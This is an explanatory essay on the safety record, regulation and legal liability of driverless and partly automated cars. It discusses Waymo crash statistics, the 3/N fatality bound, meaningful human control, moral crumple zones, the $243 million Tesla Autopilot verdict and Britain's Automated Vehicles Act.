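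He is right that nobody can list every improvised signal in advance, but engineers don't always need to, because a general rule can cover signals they didn't foresee. A rule against overtaking a moving police car with flashing lights would have covered the traffic break, even if nobody at Waymo knew what one was. Another rule could keep an officer's order to stop in force until somebody cancels it, even if the cameras can no longer see the officer. General rules also cause new problems. If the officer leaves while a lorry blocks the view, a car following the second rule might wait for a signal that never comes. It could then ask a remote person for help, which is one reason to combine limits with remote assistance.

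### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars seem to crash much less often than human drivers do. The main peer-reviewed evidence is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. They compared the company's crash rate, based on its driverless mileage through January 2025 and the crashes it had reported to NHTSA, with an estimate of how often human drivers crash in the same areas and on similar roads.

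| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions between vehicles at junctions, any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Collisions between vehicles at junctions, airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| All crashes, suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |

The interval in the last row is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even its lower end is a 39% reduction compared with human drivers. Waymo's cars also had fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and Kusano and colleagues found no type of crash that was significantly more common than with human drivers.

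Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, from the insurer Swiss Re and from Waymo, studied 25.3 million driverless miles in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024). They counted two injury claims, compared with 26 expected from human drivers, and nine property damage claims, compared with 78 expected. An insurer loses money when it misjudges risk, so it has a reason to get this right, but Waymo's staff were involved in this study too.

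The company has since published larger figures of its own, which are not peer-reviewed. In June 2026 it claimed more than 170 million miles and 13 times fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Potter reports that by November it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

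Independent researchers should repeat these comparisons, because they depend on judgments about which human crashes to count and how to correct for the many that people never report. But the measured difference is large enough that modest errors in those judgments wouldn't erase it. Kusano and colleagues compared driving only on city streets, which is a more serious limitation. Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, nine months after their data end. Their study therefore can't show that Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways, where the work-zone failures happened.

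### Why a low crash rate can hide a repeated failure

Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers have 400 injury crashes per 100 million miles and robotaxis have 80. Waymo reported 24 incursions into work zones and closed lanes in 2026. None injured anyone, but if one in ten had, adding those crashes would raise the robotaxis' total from 80 to about 82, still 79% below the total for human drivers. Nearly all the added risk would fall on road crews, so a worker who spends every night in a work zone couldn't ignore it, though a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi sensibly could.

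The number of crashes can also rise while the rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, although accidents per million miles have been going down.

Robotaxis also make mistakes in clusters. If 100 human drivers come to a confusing road closure one after another, each with a 1% chance of driving into it, on average one will, and the chance that ten or more do is roughly one in ten million. If 100 robotaxis run identical software that misreads 1% of closures, the average is the same, but all 100 cars drive into one closure in a hundred and none drive into the rest. Real robotaxis arrive at different times and see slightly different scenes, so they don't all behave identically. Still, seven Waymos made the same kind of mistake on 18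 May, and a city that had planned for one such mistake a night wouldn't have been ready for seven.

Human drivers do influence each other, as the cars that followed one another past the school bus in Austin show. Identical software also has a great advantage over human drivers, because once engineers find a fault, they can update every car. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days for the school-bus recall.

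### How many miles without a death are enough?

Deaths matter most, and they are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. If a fleet has an average of λ deaths per mile, its chance of driving N miles without any is

P = e^(−λN).

To find the highest death rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%. Then λN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the upper limit is

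λ = 3/N.

A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death could still have a true rate as high as three deaths per 100 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this to automated vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company needs 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would take about 12 and a half years. A fleet covering four million miles a week would take about 69 weeks. That pace is plausible for Waymo, whose fleet was covering two million miles a week in October 2025 and has more than doubled in size since.

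But by the end of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes that involved Waymo's driverless cars. In one, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck him. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the distance needed rises to about 580 million miles, or 145 weeks. Counting both deaths is harsh on Waymo, because the national rate counts a death in a two-car crash once but includes the miles of both cars. Leaving them out would be too generous, because the national rate includes deaths no matter who caused the crash.

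The calculation assumes that λ stays the same for all N miles, so a software update makes it less certain. The version with the school-bus fault ran on most of the fleet for about eight weeks, or 16 million miles at two million miles a week. Even with no deaths over that distance, 3/N would allow a death rate as high as 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the national rate.

If a regulator restarted the mileage count after every update, the company would have a reason to delay fixes. How much of the old record still applies depends on what the engineers changed, and an outsider can't judge that from the mileage.

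Counting less severe crashes gives a quicker answer. If the fleet has 0.8 crashes with injuries per million miles, eight weeks at the same mileage should produce about 13. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 26, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. A company could detect a badly harmful update within two months. But the school-bus fault caused no collisions, so a regulator who counted only crashes would have missed it. Somebody also has to count the times a car passes a stopped bus or enters a closed road.

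### What regulators can do within days

NHTSA doesn't license cars before they go on the road. It investigates defects and can force a recall, which usually takes months, but it can start quickly when companies have to report an event. Companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles, and one such report led NHTSA to open an inquiry five days after the collision with the child in Santa Monica (NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)). The school-bus inquiry took 25 days to open and depended on a television report. Requiring companies to report serious traffic violations even when there is no crash would remove much of the extra delay.

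A state that issues permits can act much faster. California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit five days after the traffic-break incident, without needing to know why the software had failed or having to stop the rest of the service. But a regulator that can act quickly still needs its own access to the recordings. After the earlier Cruise crash, the DMV took 22 days to suspend the company's driverless permits entirely. It said Cruise hadn't at first shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to filing a false report.

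A broad suspension can also do harm. If robotaxis have 80% fewer crashes with injuries, taking them off city streets sends their passengers back to more dangerous cars. Banning them only from freeways gives up much less known benefit, because nobody has yet published comparable evidence for freeways. The same reasoning favours keeping them away from schools for an hour each morning and afternoon over suspending the whole service.

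Lifting a restriction is harder than imposing one. The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company returned to freeways in June with software meant to do much of this, but by October its cars had again entered closed lanes. The 3/N formula can help here too, if N counts closures instead of miles. To show with 95% confidence that the software enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, Waymo's cars would have to pass 3,000 closures without entering one. The closures would have to be varied, since repeatedly passing the same one proves little.

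Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can stop the car before it reaches a road crew. If a specialist takes over to keep the car out of a closed lane, that would have to count as a software failure, even though no incident occurred. The DMV should decide how many closures it wants the tests to include, and what counts as a failure, before Waymo submits its results.

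## Who answers for the harm when people and machines share control?

California's DMV can bar a company's cars from freeways, but courts have to settle who was at fault and order compensation for injured people. That is harder when a person and a machine were both controlling the car. If a court blames only the driver, the manufacturer has little reason to build a car that people can actually supervise, but blaming only the manufacturer excuses a driver who was reading messages.

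### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to work out what kind of control makes it fair to hold someone responsible. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it without defining it in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

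Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Its behavior must change when those reasons change, so acting correctly in one case isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that told wolves from huskies very well, but did it by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A car would have the same flaw if it slowed down outside a school only because its map marked a slow zone. People want it to slow down because of the children, but it would go too fast if the children gathered just beyond the zone.

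Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They don't have to be at the controls when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to control a car by the time it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

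A supervised car can fail the tracing condition because nobody involved both understands the limits of the car and its driver and takes responsibility for it. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes a manufacturer that knows the limits of its software and of human attention but shifts responsibility to drivers through its terms and conditions. The driver accepts the responsibility but badly overestimates the car, or their own ability to take over.

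A driver might rest a hand on the wheel and think about work while the software steers towards a stopped lorry it hasn't detected. The driver has a strong reason to avoid the lorry, but neither the driver nor the software is responding to that reason, so tracking fails even though the hand on the wheel satisfies a torque sensor.

A taxi with no human driver can still meet both conditions. It has to give way to pedestrians and follow the traffic rules people have chosen, and someone at the company has to know where it fails, have the power to restrict it and accept responsibility for the result. A driverless taxi can also fail these conditions, as one operated by Cruise did when it dragged a woman along the road. There was an overwhelming reason for the car to stay where it was, but its software did not register it.

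The theory of meaningful human control leaves open whose reasons a system should track. Tesla used to let its European drivers set a speed 50% over the limit. A car tracks the driver's reasons if it follows such a setting and the legislators' if it blocks it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about this, and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. Their conditions are good for showing that nobody is properly responsible, but less useful to a jury that must divide blame between two parties who both had some control.

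### What drivers felt in a simulator

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared drivers' sense of control with their behaviour. If drivers could judge their own control, a manufacturer could measure it by asking them. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and recruited at Delft University of Technology, used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower vehicles while others came towards it. Participants could steer but not brake or accelerate.

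Each participant drove once by hand and eight times with automated steering, four times in each of two modes:

- **Shared control.** The person and the software could both apply force to the wheel at the same time.
- **Traded control.** The software gave up the steering when the person pushed hard enough, and gradually took it back once they had eased off for a second.

During every automated run, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the participant had to prevent the collision. After each run, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much control they felt they had, how responsible they felt and whether the car had understood their intentions.

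Drivers reacted faster under shared control and stayed further from a collision, which gives some support to designs that keep the driver steering. But slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Complacency seems an unlikely explanation, because drivers under shared control tended to report more control and still reacted faster. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger push on the wheel, which may make drivers feel more in control.

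That result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The researchers tested 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings, and if the tests were independent, at least one result this strong (p = 0.014) would appear by chance about 19% of the time. They confirmed only one prediction, that people feel less understood when the wheel pushes against them. That feeling was an illusion, because the software was following a recorded path and couldn't adapt to anyone.

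Participants gave high ratings for responsibility in both modes. But they had much more reason to stay alert than a car owner on an uneventful motorway, because the researchers had warned them that they would need to step in and the software failed once in every run of about 100 seconds. George and colleagues also point out that people can feel in control when they have little ability to change the outcome. A company therefore can't show that its customers have meaningful control by surveying them or having them click "I accept".

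### The moral crumple zone

A driver who has accepted responsibility is also convenient to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little real control, which protects the system's reputation.

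One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only whether the control system had sent the command, not the valve's actual position. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had misread the situation while relying on misleading instruments.

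People also blame the drivers of partly automated cars even when those drivers had little chance of preventing the crash, according to work by Beckers and colleagues (2022) cited by Mukherjee and colleagues. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber, which partly fits Elish's pattern. But the driver could have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. Elish's idea is a good reason to look further up the chain of decisions after a crash, but a court can't use it to determine how much control is too little for blame.

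### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone during a call and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the Tahoe. She died and he was severely injured.

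According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee made several bad decisions. He pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45 mph limit, and he used Autopilot on a two-lane road, although the instructions limited its use to divided highways without crossing traffic. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed the car badly because it let drivers switch Autopilot on outside its operating conditions and did too little to make them pay attention. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car, including one on that drive. Each disabled Autopilot only until he put the car into park and back into drive. An expert for the victims said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, which Tesla called speculative. Even Tesla's present week-long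 suspension might not have stopped him. It applies after five strikeouts, but his came about four days apart on average, and at that spacing each would expire before the next under the present rules. He would have reached five only if they were bunched together.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla owes its share, about $42.6 million. McGee won't pay the rest because he had already settled separately and wasn't a defendant (Reuters (2025)). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

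The two sides also disagreed about the sum, although they had agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla said this meant three times its own share, for a total of $172 million, and the victims said it meant three times the whole award, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla (2025) then asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, partly because the jury had heard statements by Elon Musk and evidence about other accidents. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

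Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and was still arguing in November that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association that supports Tesla says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang (2026), *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). McGee's car had recorded his inattention 23 times, which weakens the association's argument because it suggests that his behaviour was foreseeable.

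The verdict does not fit neatly with the idea of a moral crumple zone. McGee had plenty of control, since he chose the speed and stopped attending to the driving, and the jury gave him most of the blame. But it also held Tesla partly responsible. Tesla had come close to describing a crumple zone in its own marketing when it told viewers of a 2016 video that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

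Elish's worry is more realistic when the driver is hurt, as in most fatal Autopilot crashes. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that in most American states, a driver who was 67% to blame would collect nothing. Tesla could then owe $243 million if the car kills a bystander but nothing if it kills its owner, even with the same defect and the same split of fault.

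Product liability also requires the victim to find the defect, which is difficult when it lies in software that only the manufacturer can examine. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to make this easier. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if the defect is likely and technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

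### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for harm. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. A supervised system such as Tesla's can't qualify, however well it drives, so the person behind the wheel keeps the full responsibility of a driver.

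Some authorised cars will need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, this person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, including for speeding or dangerous driving. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. The company that vouches for the car, its "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

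If the car asks the user to take over, the user's immunity lasts until the end of a transition period. A moral crumple zone could form at that point. If the period were ten seconds, a user who took as long to steady the steering as the drivers in the Leeds simulator could become legally responsible almost half a minute before they could drive well. The Act does require the car to allow enough time and to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, so the risk depends largely on how much time regulators accept as enough.

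Other authorised cars will not need anyone on board who can drive. Their journeys require a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way. If a robotaxi stalls at a traffic light that is out, the operator has to deal with it, whether the cause was bad software, a lost connection or too few staff. The same company can be both the licensed operator and the authorised entity.

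Regulators will be able to fine these companies, order them to put things right, and suspend or withdraw their permission. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information commits a crime, and the penalties are heavier if a death or serious injury follows. The Act also bans marketing that is likely to make people think a supervised car can drive itself. American victims had to raise this problem in court.

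Benavides' family and Angulo waited more than six years just for a verdict. A British law from 2018 can spare victims such a wait by requiring the insurer of a self-driving car to compensate the people the car injures. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Most of the British system is not yet in force. The government was collecting evidence on the detailed rules until March 2026 and plans to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 under separate permits. No British court has yet had to decide how to divide responsibility between a user and a company.

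### Giving a ticket to a car without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. Californian officers can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice doesn't carry a fine by itself, but the DMV can consider it when deciding what the company's permit should allow.

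In Texas, when an automated driving system is on, the law treats the system's owner as the operator for traffic offences, even if the owner is a company and nobody is in the car. Police can cite the company much as they would cite a driver.

The Texas rule makes it clear whom to cite, but traffic penalties affect a company differently from a person, who may lose their licence after several tickets. Suppose police had fined Waymo a hypothetical $1,000 for each of its 24 incursions into work zones and closed lanes in 2026. At an assumed fare of $20, Waymo's 400,000 rides a week would bring in $8 million, so the $24,000 in fines would be 0.3% of one week's revenue. California's notice could matter much more if the DMV is willing to restrict a permit over repeated violations.

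### Where remote staff stand

When a remote agent in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals, the car broke Texas law. Texas holds the owner of the driving system responsible for the offence. That seems fair to the agent, who had only a video and an ambiguous question to go on.

Koopman suggests that a Waymo arguably drops to SAE Level 2 for a few tens of seconds when it requests help from a remote agent, before returning to Level 4. If a court agreed, the agent would be the driver during that time. States would then have to decide whether the agent needs a local driving licence and work out how they could prosecute one in the Philippines. But an agent who answers one question isn't supervising the car as a Level 2 driver must. The narrower duty of a "decider", to take reasonable care over each answer, fits better. The law could treat agents as drivers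 only if they steer or brake.

If a human agent carelessly gives a robotaxi bad advice and someone is harmed, the victim usually doesn't need to sue the agent. In American and British law, an employer normally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work. The robotaxi company's liability is less certain if the agent works for a contractor, so a permit could require the company to accept liability for everyone who advises its cars.

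Criminal law is harder to arrange this way, and remote staff could become the next moral crumple zone. Because the company logs every answer they give, they are easy to identify, but the manager who decided how many cars each of them should serve is not. German law defines the technical supervisor's duties, so the person in that role at least knows what they have to answer for. In Britain, the licensed operator is responsible for the response to a problem, wherever its staff are.

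### If the company is responsible, is anyone?

Critics object that a company can be responsible without any one person in it being responsible. Suppose a perception engineer knows that the software sometimes misses road closures, but assumes that the operations team keeps the cars away from them. The operations manager knows where the closures are, but thinks the software can handle them. An executive approves the launch because both teams report that they are ready. If a car then hits a road worker, the engineer, the manager and the executive can each truthfully say that they did their job.

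Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap in the military between programmers, who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders, who feel responsible but overestimate what the weapon can do. Adding people can widen the gap, because each person then has more colleagues to rely on.

Supporters of licensing reply that the law can name the responsible party in advance. Britain's licensed operator can't escape a fine or the loss of its licence by showing that neither of two departments was responsible for preventing a mistake, because the operator had to make sure there were no such gaps. This is a good answer for compensation and penalties, since a company can pay far more than an engineer could and can change the whole fleet.

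Making the licence-holder responsible only partly meets the philosophers' tracing condition, which requires a person who understands the system, because the licence-holder can be a company in which nobody does. A company could also appoint a safety manager to take the blame, who would then be in the same position as a driver blamed for a system they couldn't control. The test should be whether that manager can stop the service. At Waymo, a safety committee restricted freeway driving in April 2026 after cars had entered work zones. A named person who has that power and must sign the safety case would come close to meeting the tracing condition.

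### What each rule rewards

Companies respond to what a rule costs them, which isn't always what its authors had in mind.

| Rule | What it rewards | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|
| The supervising driver is responsible | Thorough warnings, and calling a system "supervised" for as long as possible | Whether people can really supervise it |
| American product liability | Limiting where a system works, monitoring drivers, settling before a trial | Defects that victims can't prove |
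| Tickets for the system's owner | Avoiding offences that police can see | Repeated offences, if fines are small |
| Notices to the permit authority | Fixing a fault before it costs the company its permit | Anything the authority doesn't follow up |
| British insurers pay first | Cars that are cheap to insure | Rare faults that hardly affect premiums |
| British authorisation and operator licences | Reporting faults, and enough staff to respond to problems | Whatever the regulator lacks the skill to check |

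Without punitive damages, Tesla would pay 33% of the harm in Benavides. At that share, if a better lockout cost half as much as the harm it prevented, society would gain from it, but Tesla would save money by leaving it out. With punitive damages, Tesla pays about 1.9 times the harm. The excess can make up for other crashes, because many victims never sue and others can't prove their case. If a little over half of all victims in such crashes collected 1.9 times their harm, Tesla's total payments would roughly equal the harm it helped to cause.

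Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the $243 million crash verdict against Tesla could stifle innovation (Kang (2026), *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of victims' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley (2026), *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Either could be right, depending on how often victims collect, and confidential settlements make that hard to find out.

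Penalties for causing harm can also give a company a reason to hide it. Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000 for its false report about the woman its car had dragged, a small sum for a company that General Motors had spent billions on. Losing its California permit did Cruise far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis about a year later. Companies have to lose less by reporting harm honestly than by hiding it, even when the harm is terrible, or regulators will learn about the worst failures last.
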